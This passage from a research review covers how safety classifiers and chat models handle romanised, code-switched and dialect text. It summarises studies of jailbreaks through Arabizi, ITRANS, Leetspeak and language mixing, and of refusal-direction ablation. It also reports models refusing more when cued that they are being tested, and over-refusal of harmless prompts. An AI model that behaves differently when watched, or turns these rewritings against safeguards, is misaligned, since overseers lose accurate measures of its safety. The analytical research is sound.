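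About a fifth of the Singlish texts also come from an automated search for messages that five systems would misclassify. Llama Guard 3 and AWS Bedrock Guardrails were among the five, so they are at a disadvantage compared with systems the search didn't target, such as Qwen3Guard.

The same team built LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore that the government uses. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, report that it scored 88.1 on RabakBench's Singlish texts, while the best rival they tested scored 69.6. They didn't test WildGuard, Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, which all score around 80, so the lead is smaller than their comparison suggests. LionGuard 2's score may also be inflated because one set of three language models labelled both its training data and the RabakBench texts, and the classifier may have learned those models' labelling quirks as well as Singlish.

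Tan and colleagues ran one paired test, using random changes to capital letters, punctuation and spelling. F1 fell from 87.1 to 85.6 for LionGuard 2 and from 64.0 to 52.2 for OpenAI's moderation service, but rose from 58.4 to 64.2 for the earlier version of LionGuard. Errors are unlikely to make Singlish clearer, so the earlier version may have started flagging more text as unsafe regardless of content, as Llama Guard 3 apparently did with romanised Bangla. Flagging more text raises F1 on this test set because three quarters of the texts are unsafe.

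Their experiments with training data are more informative because the type of classifier stays the same. The classifier averaged an F1 of 80.3 when trained only on comments from Singaporean forums and 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets. Training on both gave 81.5, only 1.2 points more than training on the forum comments alone.

Tan and colleagues had a language model translate local comments into Malay and Tamil, but the translations lowered the classifier's scores, so they removed them. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that the language model had either softened the abuse or missed its context. The code-switched Bangla prompts also began as machine translations. If translation programs tend to make these errors, those prompts may be milder than the originals, and a guard that lets one through is not always wrong.

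## Refusal rates of chat models on romanised and code-switched requests

A harmful request that gets past a guard model does no damage if the chat model refuses it. An early study, *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024), found that GPT-4's direct refusals fell from 92.12% in standard Arabic to 13.27% in a Latin transliteration, while its unsafe answers rose only from 2.50% to 12.12%. A drop in refusals can therefore greatly overstate the rise in harmful answers, and later studies are most useful where they report both rates.

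### Requests that mix languages

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, measured refusals and unsafe answers separately. They had GPT-4o blend human translations of 315 harmful prompts into prompts that mix nearly eight languages on average. GPT-4o also graded the answers. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Refusals, English | Refusals, mixed | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, mixed |
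|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.8 | 52.7 | 15.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.2 | 54.2 | 13.7 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.0 | 67.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 45.1 | 16.3 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 94.4 | 52.1 | 20.5 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.9 | 53.9 | 18.1 | 43.2 |

Refusals fell by 32 to 51 percentage points, but unsafe answers rose by only 2 to 26. The paper's headline figure of 46.7% more successful attacks than in English doesn't match this table. Averaged over these six models, the unsafe rate more than doubled, from 14% to 30%, and 46.7% is the unsafe rate for Qwen alone.

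A reply that opens with an apology and then gives unsafe details counts as both a refusal and an unsafe answer. At least 14% of GPT-3.5's replies to English prompts did this, because its refusal and unsafe rates add up to 114%. On the mixed prompts they add up to 82%, so at least 18% of its replies neither refused nor gave an unsafe answer. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the minimum is 30%. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude trained on the dataset, published by Anthropic, that most of the prompts come from, which may partly explain its low unsafe rate.

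Hardly anyone writes in eight languages at once, but Yoo and colleagues report that mixing two also produced more unsafe answers than using one. However, they averaged over every pair of ten languages, including pairs that few people would mix, such as Italian and Javanese.

In a more recent experiment with simpler mixtures, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 190 harmful English requests from two published datasets and translated one part, another part or both into Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of each request. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of every version. Mistral Small 4 refused 88.4% of the all-English version and as few as 73.7% of one mixed version. A single refusal rate for code-switched text would hide the effect of which part was translated, which changed Mistral's rate by 13.7 points in Spanish but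 by only 2.6 in Chinese. The Chinese difference could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also checked how reliable the two measures are. Two people labelled a sample of 185 replies, and an author settled the few unresolved cases. The language model used as the main judge agreed with the final labels on refusal for 182 replies and on unsafe content for 178. In a pilot, replacing the judge with another model raised Gemini's measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%. Refusals can be measured more reliably than unsafe content but are less informative about harm.

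A judge that can only choose between "safe" and "unsafe" can also count confused replies as safe. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a volunteer team tested Tiny Aya, a multilingual model, on harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. A two-way judge would have called 96% of the replies safe, but only 66% were refusals. Most of the rest were confused, for example because the model translated the prompt or answered in the wrong language. The team expects better models to understand such prompts, but doesn't know whether they will then refuse or comply.

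### Answers to Bangla prompts

The most useful results on romanised text come from the Bangla benchmark. Kabir and colleagues had six chat models answer its 1,351 unsafe prompts in all three written forms. The models were expected to give useful answers to offensive prompts, and to respond to harmful or severe ones with a refusal, a safe redirection or information that strictly reduces harm.

On average, the models replied appropriately to 78.3% of prompts in Bangla script, 77.0% of code-switched prompts and 68.0% of romanised prompts. Yet the share of harmful and severe prompts they complied with hardly changed, at 35.8%, 36.6% and 34.0% respectively. Romanisation apparently made the replies worse without making the models more compliant.

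Part of the explanation is that the compliance rate leaves out the offensive prompts. The share of appropriate replies to those prompts fell from 78.3% to 63.3% under romanisation, which accounts for about a third of the overall drop. Nearly all of that decline came from Command A+, which fell from 71.0% to 25.2%, and TigerLLM, from 75.8% to 32.8%. The other four models changed by less than four percentage points. Kabir and colleagues suspect that Command A+ and TigerLLM didn't understand the romanised prompts.

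The averages also combine models whose results changed in opposite directions. The next table covers only harmful and severe prompts. Its shares of inappropriate responses are calculated from the published scores for each label.

| Model | Inappropriate, Bangla script | Inappropriate, romanised | Complied, Bangla script | Complied, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.3 | 25.6 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
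| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.1 | 33.2 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31.0 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 |
| Command A+ | 19.2 | 30.6 | 32.0 | 17.8 |
| TigerLLM | 29.0 | 32.0 | 39.8 | 21.9 |

The first four models complied more often with romanised prompts, by 5.3 points on average. Command A+ and TigerLLM complied less often, by 16.1 points on average, so average compliance across the six models fell.

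Command A+ did not become safer on romanised prompts. It gave inappropriate replies to 30.6% of them but complied with only 17.8%, so at least 12.8% of its replies were inappropriate but did not help with the request. The minimum for TigerLLM is 10.1%. These replies probably answered a different question or were nonsense. They lower the appropriate-response rate without raising the compliance rate.

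A reply can comply and be appropriate, for example by giving safety advice. In Bangla script, the models complied with 35.8% of these prompts but gave inappropriate replies to 21.7%, so at least 14% of replies complied appropriately. Under romanisation, that minimum is 3.5%. If the models replaced careful partial help with careless help, inappropriate replies would increase and compliance would stay the same. Llama 4 may have done this, since its inappropriate replies rose by 12 points and its compliance by only 4, but more off-topic replies would produce the same numbers.

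The compliance figures are also uncertain. The two judges agreed on whether a reply complied for only 48.2% of replies, partly because they sometimes marked a reply as complying while rating the amount of help at zero. On the scale for amount of help, only 5% to 22% of replies to harmful and severe prompts gave material or direct assistance. GPT-4.1 mini's compliance figure of 53.0% therefore doesn't mean it gave dangerous help half the time.

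GPT-4.1 mini is still the clearest case of romanisation weakening refusals. It handled offensive prompts about equally well in both scripts (84.7% and 83.8%), so it seems to have understood romanised Bangla, but its rate of inappropriate replies to harmful and severe prompts rose by 13 points when they were romanised. In one example, it refused a request in Bangla script to write misinformation about a political candidate, but complied when the request was in Latin letters.

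Content sometimes matters more than script. Most of the prompts are translations or adaptations of English ones, but the 108 from BanglaSafe draw on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. The models replied appropriately to only 53.9% of these prompts in Bangla script and 53.1% in Latin letters. On translated prompts from MultiJail, the rate fell from 83.3% in Bangla script to 64.0% in Latin letters. A test that uses only translated prompts could exaggerate the effect of script and miss a larger weakness in how models handle local crimes.

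These results also show that classification can differ widely from refusal. As classifiers, the six models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe Bangla-script prompts safe, but as assistants they replied inappropriately to only 21.7% of the same prompts. Classification scores and appropriate replies were still correlated, at 0.84, across the 18 combinations of model and written form.

### Recognising distress in Roman Urdu

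Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, tested models on 400 messages in English, in Roman Urdu mixed with English, and in Roman Urdu alone. The models answered only yes or no to whether each message contained a risk, such as a threat or severe distress. This task is closer to a guard model's job than to deciding whether to refuse a request. The table gives the percentage of messages in which each model detected a risk, first for all four risk categories and then for passive suicidal thoughts alone, such as feeling that one is waiting rather than living.

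| Model | All: English | All: mixed | All: Roman Urdu | Suicidal: English | Suicidal: mixed | Suicidal: Roman Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49 | 45 | 46 | 95 | 78 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 47 | 57 | 96 | 81 | 91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72 | 76 | 80 | 96 | 89 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 52 | 48 | 96 | 62 | 79 |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 72 | 66 | 73 | 97 | 69 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 17 | 17 | 81 | 30 | 53 |
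| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 | 43 | 91 | 59 | 77 |

In Jamil and Rafi's table, three of the seven models detected more risks overall in pure Roman Urdu than in English, although the paper says detection is consistently highest in English. The test has no harmless messages, so flagging more text of any kind raises the score, as with HateCheck's misspelled sentences. Some of the messages are also doubtful examples of risk. One example of coercion is "A person presents disagreement as unnecessary drama", and failing to flag it is hardly a serious mistake.

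The results on suicidal thoughts are more convincing, because the models detected most of these messages in English. All seven did worst on the mixed version, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 81% to 30%. Code-switching had much less effect in the Bangla study, but there the Bangla words stayed in Bangla script, while Jamil and Rafi's mixed messages are entirely in Latin letters. Combining romanisation with code-switching may therefore be harder for models than either one alone. The three versions are loose translations, though, so small differences in wording could explain part of the gap.

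The right response to someone in distress is support rather than refusal, so missing such a message doesn't lead to a harmful answer in the usual sense. The study didn't examine how the models would have replied.

### Why romanised attacks seemed to fail in IndicJR

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) appears to show that models are safer when prompts are written in Latin letters. The benchmark has 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. In the main condition, each model had to reply in JSON and state whether it would comply, refuse or abstain. Averaged over 12 models, attack success fell from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% in Latin letters. It was 48.8% for prompts that alternated lines of native script and romanised text, which isn't code-switching because the language stays the same.

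"Attack success" here means that a model agreed to do a harmless task. The tasks were built on Wikipedia passages and surrounded with wording typical of attempts to get round a model's safety training. The lower figure for romanised text therefore means that models agreed to fewer harmless tasks, perhaps because they were more suspicious of romanised text or had trouble reading it.

The JSON format could lower the figure further. According to the paper, a reply that breaks the format counts as abstaining, so a model that can't follow the format looks as safe as one that refuses. The results for Sarvam 1, an Indian model, don't fit this rule. It produced valid JSON only 18.6% of the time but has an attack success rate of 95.9%, which suggests that the calculation left out invalid replies. The paper doesn't report how many romanised prompts ended in refusals, abstentions or invalid replies,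 so the cause of the drop remains uncertain.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the drop in attack success to tokenisers splitting romanised words into more pieces, but their own measurements give little support to this. The correlation between the change in tokens per character and the change in attack success is only 0.09, and attack success fell slightly less where romanisation added more tokens, the opposite of what their explanation predicts.

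The models also differ too much for one explanation to cover them all. Romanisation lowered attack success by 9 points for GPT-4o, 64 for Gemma 2 and 59 for Command A. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, the related Command A+ was one of the two models that seemed not to understand romanised Bangla, so poor comprehension is a plausible cause of at least Command A's drop.

Refusal rates in JSON replies are a poor guide to ordinary conversation. When the harmless tasks contained no suspicious wording, GPT-4o refused 65.4% of them in JSON and none in free text. Asking a model to state a decision seems to make it refuse much more often.

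The benchmark's free-form condition, with 2,580 prompts, neither confirms nor contradicts the result on romanised text. Attack success was between 93% and 100% for every model, and the paper doesn't break it down by script. Rates this high would leave almost no room for a difference between scripts. They aren't alarming, because they reflect answers to harmless questions. The condition also includes 60 openly harmful requests, of which the models failed to refuse between 12% and 21%, again with no breakdown by script.

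### Dialect and stated identity

Informal spelling can also signal who the writer is. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models respond differently when users state their identity than when their writing suggests it. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B to complete about 2,200 sentences on politics, religion, race and gender. The instruction was in standard English, with or without a stated identity, or in a dialect. The dialects were Singlish and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which the researchers marked with spellings such as "wif" for "with".

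The paper concludes that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that cuts refusals to nearly zero. Qwen never refused, so the finding depends entirely on Gemma. Even for Gemma, only 38 of the 1,743 replies counted as refusals declined the task. The other 1,705 were "soft refusals", which include asking the user for the full prompt, a fairly natural response when the prompt is only half a sentence.

| Instruction to Gemma | Soft refusals |
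|---|---|
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 |
| Standard English, user says he is White or Singaporean | 424 on average |
| AAVE, no stated identity | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

AAVE produced slightly more soft refusals than the same instruction in standard English with no stated identity. The large drop appears only when AAVE is compared with prompts that state an identity. The experiment mainly shows that Gemma asked for clarification much more often when users stated an identity, and most often when they said they were Black. That is a real difference in service, but it isn't evidence that dialect gets past safety training.

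Soft refusals fell from 95 to 16 with the Singlish instruction. The study used only one instruction per dialect, though, and the Singlish one may just have made the task clearer. None of the requests was harmful, so the study can't show whether models refuse fewer dangerous requests in dialect.

### Refusing harmless requests

People who write informally also lose out if models refuse their ordinary questions. Estimated refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, while GPT-4o's highest rate was 2.00%, in Zulu. In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and several African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts. The researchers think the models reacted to words that sounded unsafe and ignored the meaning of the sentence.

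*TukaBench* also counts "deflections", meaning replies that are off target or incoherent. These were more common in the African languages than in English, while refusal rates for harmless prompts did not clearly differ. A low refusal rate alone doesn't show that a model serves people well, because an irrelevant reply helps a user no more than a refusal does.

Both studies compare languages rather than different ways of writing one language. Zhou and colleagues also tested 50 harmless prompts with parts in Chinese or Spanish. Translating one part instead of the other changed refusal rates by −8 to +6 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few prompts, the test could easily have missed a real effect of several points.

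### The newest models

Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5.4-mini's steady refusals are encouraging, but Zhou and colleagues tested it on Chinese and Spanish, which have a great deal of training text, and not on romanised text. Das and colleagues gave romanised, code-switched instructions to two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but measured accuracy on ordinary tasks rather than refusals. Gemini's average accuracy fell from 61.4% in English to 54.1% on the most heavily mixed text, and Claude's fell by about the same amount.

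Anthropic's summary of its pre-release refusal tests on Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It doesn't break these results down by language or script, so it is unclear whether the tests included informal writing. If most of the test prompts were in English, a model that refused nearly all harmful requests in English but far fewer in romanised Bangla would still have a high overall refusal rate.

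Test results may also overstate how often models refuse in everyday use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared four open models' answers in a deployment setting with their answers after a cue that they were being tested. The cue raised refusals of harmful prompts by 14.4 points on average in Indian languages and by 10.6 points in English. The comparison doesn't establish whether models recognise test prompts without such a cue. If they do, benchmarks overstate refusal rates, probably by more in Indian languages than in English.

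## Experiments on whether models understand the requests they fail to refuse

A chat model that doesn't refuse a harmful request in Latin letters may have understood it and complied, or may have misread it. In the Bangla results, GPT-4.1 mini seemed to understand romanised prompts and complied with more of the harmful ones, while Command A+ seemed not to understand them. Developers need to know which is happening, because more refusal training won't help a model that can't understand the request.

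### Three explanations

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that a model learns to read many kinds of text from its general training data, while its safety training covers far fewer. The model then follows some harmful requests because it never learned to refuse requests written in the kinds of text that safety training left out. If this is right, models that can read more kinds of text should be more at risk. Wei and colleagues found one such case when they put 32 harmful prompts into a standard computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them, and 91% of its replies were unclear or off topic. GPT-4 could read them and answered 34%. They suggest making safety training cover as many kinds of text as the model can read.

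A model may fail to refuse a harmful request simply because it doesn't understand it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, studied two models that process images and text. In languages the models knew poorly, they gave fewer unsafe answers but also seldom refused, apparently because they didn't understand the requests. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". Qwen3-VL, whose developers used many languages at every stage of training, refused a substantial share of requests in all of them.

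*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 27 models built for particular countries. Models with lower attack success rates tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (correlation −0.81). Part of the correlation arises because each reply counts as unsafe, a refusal or irrelevant, so more replies in one category mean fewer in the others combined. Both studies compared languages rather than ways of writing one language, and judged understanding only from the replies.

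A model might also be able to work out what a request means when asked to, but not do so when it simply answers. Its replies would then be off topic, just as if it couldn't read the text, but it would pass a separate test of understanding.

| Explanation | Expected reply | Test of understanding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training is too narrow | Harmful answer | Pass | Safety training on more written forms |
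| The model can't read the text | Off topic or confused | Fail | More general training on that kind of text |
| The model can recover the meaning but doesn't use it | Off topic | Pass | Have the model decode the text first |

### What ten models did with rewritten requests

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, November 2026) tested these explanations on ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model received 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, and the same requests rewritten in Arabizi, ITRANS and Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits.

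The three rewritings help rule out different causes. People do write Arabizi, but a model may fail on it because its training data contained too little. ITRANS is reversible, so a model that knows Devanagari could in principle recover the original text. Leetspeak is still English, so poor knowledge of the language can't explain a failure.

A language model sorted the 12,000 replies into four groups. It labelled replies "on topic" if they addressed the request, whether or not they were harmful, and "unusable" if they were empty, garbled or repetitive. The table gives average percentages for the ten models.

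| Written form | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93.2 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Arabizi | 25.4 | 64.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Devanagari | 92.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| ITRANS | 31.8 | 57.5 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| English | 98.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Leetspeak | 47.8 | 51.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Refusals fell by 68 percentage points when requests were written in Arabizi instead of Arabic, but on-topic answers didn't increase. A study that counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would report that the attack success rate rose from about 7% to 75%.

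A second judge checked the 548 on-topic replies and found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of them, or 1.0% of all replies. Bin Safi's results for each model show that 50 of these 116 came from rewritten requests and 66 from requests in standard spelling, so rewriting didn't increase harmful answers across the ten models taken together. This is strong evidence against narrow safety training as the main explanation here, because it would have led to more harmful answers when requests were rewritten.

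The replies stopped after 96 tokens, which could cut off an answer before it became harmful. When Bin Safi let five of the models write up to 256 tokens, 1.5% of their replies to rewritten requests contained specific harmful content.

A refusal doesn't prove that a model understood the request, either. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that refused 99% of harmful requests in disguised text but also 99% of harmless ones.

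### Two tests of understanding

Bin Safi therefore measured understanding without asking the models to answer the requests. In one test, six models converted ITRANS back into Devanagari, and Bin Safi compared their output with the correct text character by character. Five of the six scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity on more than 97% of requests. That threshold is lenient, but their average scores were higher, between 0.77 and 0.93. However, a model could convert the letters correctly without understanding the sentence.

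The other test was multiple choice. The model received a rewritten request and had to pick its meaning from four options in the native script. The wrong options were the other requests that shared the most words with that request. Bin Safi read the model's choice from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, so the model never wrote a reply and could not refuse. Small models often favour a particular letter, so each of 50 requests appeared four times, with the right option in a different position each time.

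Some models can't handle multiple-choice questions at all, so Bin Safi included questions in which one option was an exact copy of the text above it, and discarded the results if a model picked the copy 90% of the time or less. This removed 6 of the 18 combinations of model and rewriting. In the remaining 12, the models chose the right meaning between 42% and 97.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

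Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, refused 94% of the requests in Arabic but only 5% in Arabizi. It answered 0.5% of the Arabizi requests on topic, and nearly all its remaining replies were about something else. Yet in the multiple-choice test, it picked the right meaning of the Arabizi requests 78.5% of the time.

It might have done this by matching sounds, since Arabizi spells out Arabic words. Bin Safi repeated the test with the four options in English, and Qwen3-4B's score fell to 56.5%. That is still well above chance, but the drop suggests that sound-matching had helped.

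Bin Safi compares these scores with the share of requests that each model either refused or answered on topic, and finds the multiple-choice score higher in every valid case. The comparison slightly overstates the models' understanding, because guessing scores 25% on the test and nothing in an ordinary reply. If a model can answer some questions and guesses the rest, the share it can answer is (score − 25) ÷ 75. The table applies this formula to the Arabizi test with English options. All figures are percentages of the same 50 requests.

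| Model | Right meaning chosen | Corrected for guessing | Refused or answered on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5 | 42 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0 | 51 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 51 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 34 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0 | 41 | 32 |

The gap remains for all five models, but it is much larger for the three Qwen models. On ITRANS, the same correction leaves gaps of 33 to 45 points for the Qwen models, about 5 points for Gemma 3 and none for Llama 3.1. The evidence that models understand requests they fail to refuse is therefore strong for Qwen, but probably too weak to support a general claim about language models.

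Across the valid combinations, the models refused only 18% of the requests whose meaning they had correctly identified, compared with 8% of the others. If misunderstanding were the only reason they failed to refuse, they should have refused most of the requests whose meaning they had identified, as they did when the requests were in the native script.

However, picking the right meaning from four options is easier than working it out without them. The multiple-choice scores therefore don't show how much of a request the models could understand on their own.

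### Having the model decode the request first

Bin Safi's next experiment tests whether models can recover a request's meaning but normally don't use it. Five models first rewrote each of 50 requests in its native script, or in standard spelling for Leetspeak, and then received their own version as a new request. If so, the extra step should bring refusals back. Because the experiment changes only how the request reaches the model, it is better evidence of cause than comparing test scores with refusal rates.

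Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and rewriting, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The averages for the five models, calculated from the individual results, differ greatly between the rewritings:

| Rewriting | Refused as rewritten | Refused after self-decoding | Refused in standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRANS | 33.2% | 67.2% | 92.8% |
| Leetspeak | 51.2% | 58.8% | 98.8% |
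| Arabizi | 21.6% | 24.4% | 93.2% |

The ITRANS result is convincing evidence that the models had all the information they needed to refuse. An extra step was enough to make many of them do so, raising the refusal rate from 14% to 44% for Qwen3-4B and from 34% to 86% for Gemma 3 4B.

The average gain was less than three points on Arabizi, the only one of the three that people commonly use in everyday messages. Qwen3-4B's refusals fell from 6% to zero, even though it identified most of the meanings in the multiple-choice test. Its decoded Arabizi had a similarity of 0.62 to the correct Arabic, compared with 0.90 for ITRANS. Bin Safi found that models sometimes decoded a harmful word as a harmless one and then answered the harmless request. Poor reading therefore probably explains more of the Arabizi results than the paper's title suggests.

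Models generally regained a larger share of their lost refusals where they decoded the text more accurately (correlation 0.62). Llama 3.2 3B is an extreme case, because it decoded Leetspeak badly and its refusals fell from 74% to 42%, but leaving it out only lowers the correlation to 0.58. With 50 requests per combination, six points is only three requests, so the small gains on Arabizi may be due to chance.

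The experiment shows that decoding a request is often enough to restore refusal, but not that models fail to decode the text in every case where they don't refuse. A decoded request is close to ordinary Arabic, Hindi or English, and the models already refuse most harmful requests in those forms.

### What the refusal direction adds

Researchers can also study how a model represents a request internally. At each layer, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Subtracting the average list for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, v, called a refusal direction or a harmfulness direction. A prompt's score, s = h · v, measures how far its list points along v. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that removing the direction suppresses a model's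 refusals of harmful prompts, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Bin Safi took the direction from requests in standard form and removed it while models processed rewritten requests that they had previously refused. If the refusals disappear, the model was probably using the same mechanism for both written forms. Removing a random direction had no effect.

| Model and rewriting | Requests refused or answered on topic | Refusals that disappeared |
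|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Arabizi | 52% | 100% of 17 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Arabizi | 56% | 72% of 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Arabizi | 88% | 45% of 38 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Leetspeak | 90% | 29% of 41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Leetspeak | 88% | 0% of 46 |

Bin Safi interprets these results as two cases. When a model can read little of the rewritten text, its usual refusal mechanism still works, but most requests don't trigger it. When a model reads the text well, its refusals depend on something that this single direction doesn't capture. Decoding the text could therefore help in the first case, while in the second the model may need safety training on that written form.

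The table fits a gradual change at least as well as it fits two regimes. Bin Safi groups Gemma 3 27B with the models that understand requests less well, but Gemma refused or answered as large a share of Arabizi requests as Llama 3.2 3B did of Leetspeak requests. Both examples of good understanding also involve Leetspeak, so the type of rewriting could explain the difference.

The Llama result is fairly clear, because removing the direction undid 22% to 30% of its refusals in standard English but almost none in Leetspeak. For Gemma 2 9B, the comparison depends on how refusal is measured. When a language model judged the replies, removing the direction undid 26% of refusals in standard English, about the same as in Leetspeak. When a program classified the replies by wording, the figure for standard English was 93.5%.

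Bin Safi also tried copying part of a model's internal state from the standard version of a request into its processing of the rewritten one. This was the only analysis with rules fixed in advance. The state from an unrelated harmful request restored refusals about as well as that from the matching request, so the experiment couldn't show where the model loses the meaning.

### Harmfulness signals in other languages

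Aziz and colleagues studied harmful prompts translated into languages with little training text, such as Amharic and Khmer. The three models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in well-resourced languages but 43.9% in poorly resourced ones. To test whether the models had failed to recognise the harm, they derived a harmfulness direction from ten well-resourced languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages.

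The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts in poorly resourced languages tended to score lower. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 10, and that harmful prompts score 14 in English and 9 in Khmer, while harmless ones score 4 and 2. The scores separate the two kinds in both languages, but the model would refuse the harmful ones only in English.

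This suggests recalibration as a remedy. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal states, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, and used it to decide when to add the direction. The average difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose from 34 points to 54.5. Qwen still failed to refuse some harmful prompts, even though the classifier had correctly labelled about two thirds of them harmful and added the direction.

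This resembles Bin Safi's conclusion but places the failure at a later step. Aziz and colleagues find a signal of harm while the model is processing the prompt normally, whereas Bin Safi argues that the model often doesn't recover the meaning until asked. Aziz and colleagues also don't separate off-topic replies from harmful answers, so the model may have misunderstood some of the prompts it didn't refuse. Their harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, so the scores may partly reflect subject matter. A model could recognise that a prompt mentions weapons without understanding the request.

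Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and around 90% in Bashkir and Tajik. The model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut the non-refusal rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Recalibration alone would probably not be enough for those two languages.

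In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) conclude that the harm signal is often present but too weak to trigger refusal, and that it largely collapses in the least-resourced languages. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages, including romanised and code-switched prompts. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure, which reduces the effect of differences in subject matter on the comparison.

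They also attribute failures on romanised text to a collapsed signal. But they report internal measurements only for standard translations, so this part of their explanation remains a hypothesis. Their attack success rates don't show whether it is right, because they count any coherent reply that isn't a refusal as a success. For Hindi, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15% in standard translation to 99% when romanised. Bin Safi tested the same model with requests from the same source written in ITRANS. It failed to refuse 91% of them, but answered only 25.5% on topic and gave specific harmful content for 4.5%.

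*Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) reports that a model's internal representations of phonetically misspelled and standard text are similar up to a certain layer and diverge after it.

### Stronger readers

Models stronger than the ten Bin Safi tested may behave differently. The largest of the ten, Gemma 3 27B, had the highest rates of on-topic answers to Arabizi requests (14%) and of specific harmful content (4%, or 8 of 200 replies). The other nine produced 7 such harmful replies combined. This fits Wei and colleagues' prediction that models that are better at reading requests are more at risk.

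It is only a hint, though. Gemma 3 27B failed to refuse about 3% of the same requests in Arabic, and if all of those answers were harmful, Arabizi made very little difference. On ITRANS, Gemma gave less harmful content than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The labels are also least reliable for Arabizi and ITRANS, where they matter most. Two language models agreed on whether a reply had addressed or refused the request at all for 77% of Arabizi replies and 75% of ITRANS replies, compared with 95% for Arabic.

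Some stronger models seem to read romanised text well. Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, asked five models, including the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b, to explain 53 Bangla insults. The models correctly explained 89% of the insults when they were written in Bangla script and 84% when they were written in Latin letters, though gpt-oss-120b did better on the Latin-letter versions. The study also counts repeating the insult as a safety failure, which is a poor measure when the task is to explain the word.

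If models like these seldom misread romanised requests, fewer off-topic replies will hide a gap in their safety training. GPT-4.1 mini's results on romanised Bangla already seem to fit this pattern. Researchers could run Bin Safi's multiple-choice and decoding tests on such a model to check whether it understood the requests it complied with.

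## Observations of users and moderation on social media

Social media users choose their own wording, whereas researchers chose it in nearly all the tests described so far. Some users change a spelling because they believe a filter will catch the usual one. Observers can count these spellings and ask users about them, but they can rarely see how the filter treated the posts.

### Respelled tags on Instagram

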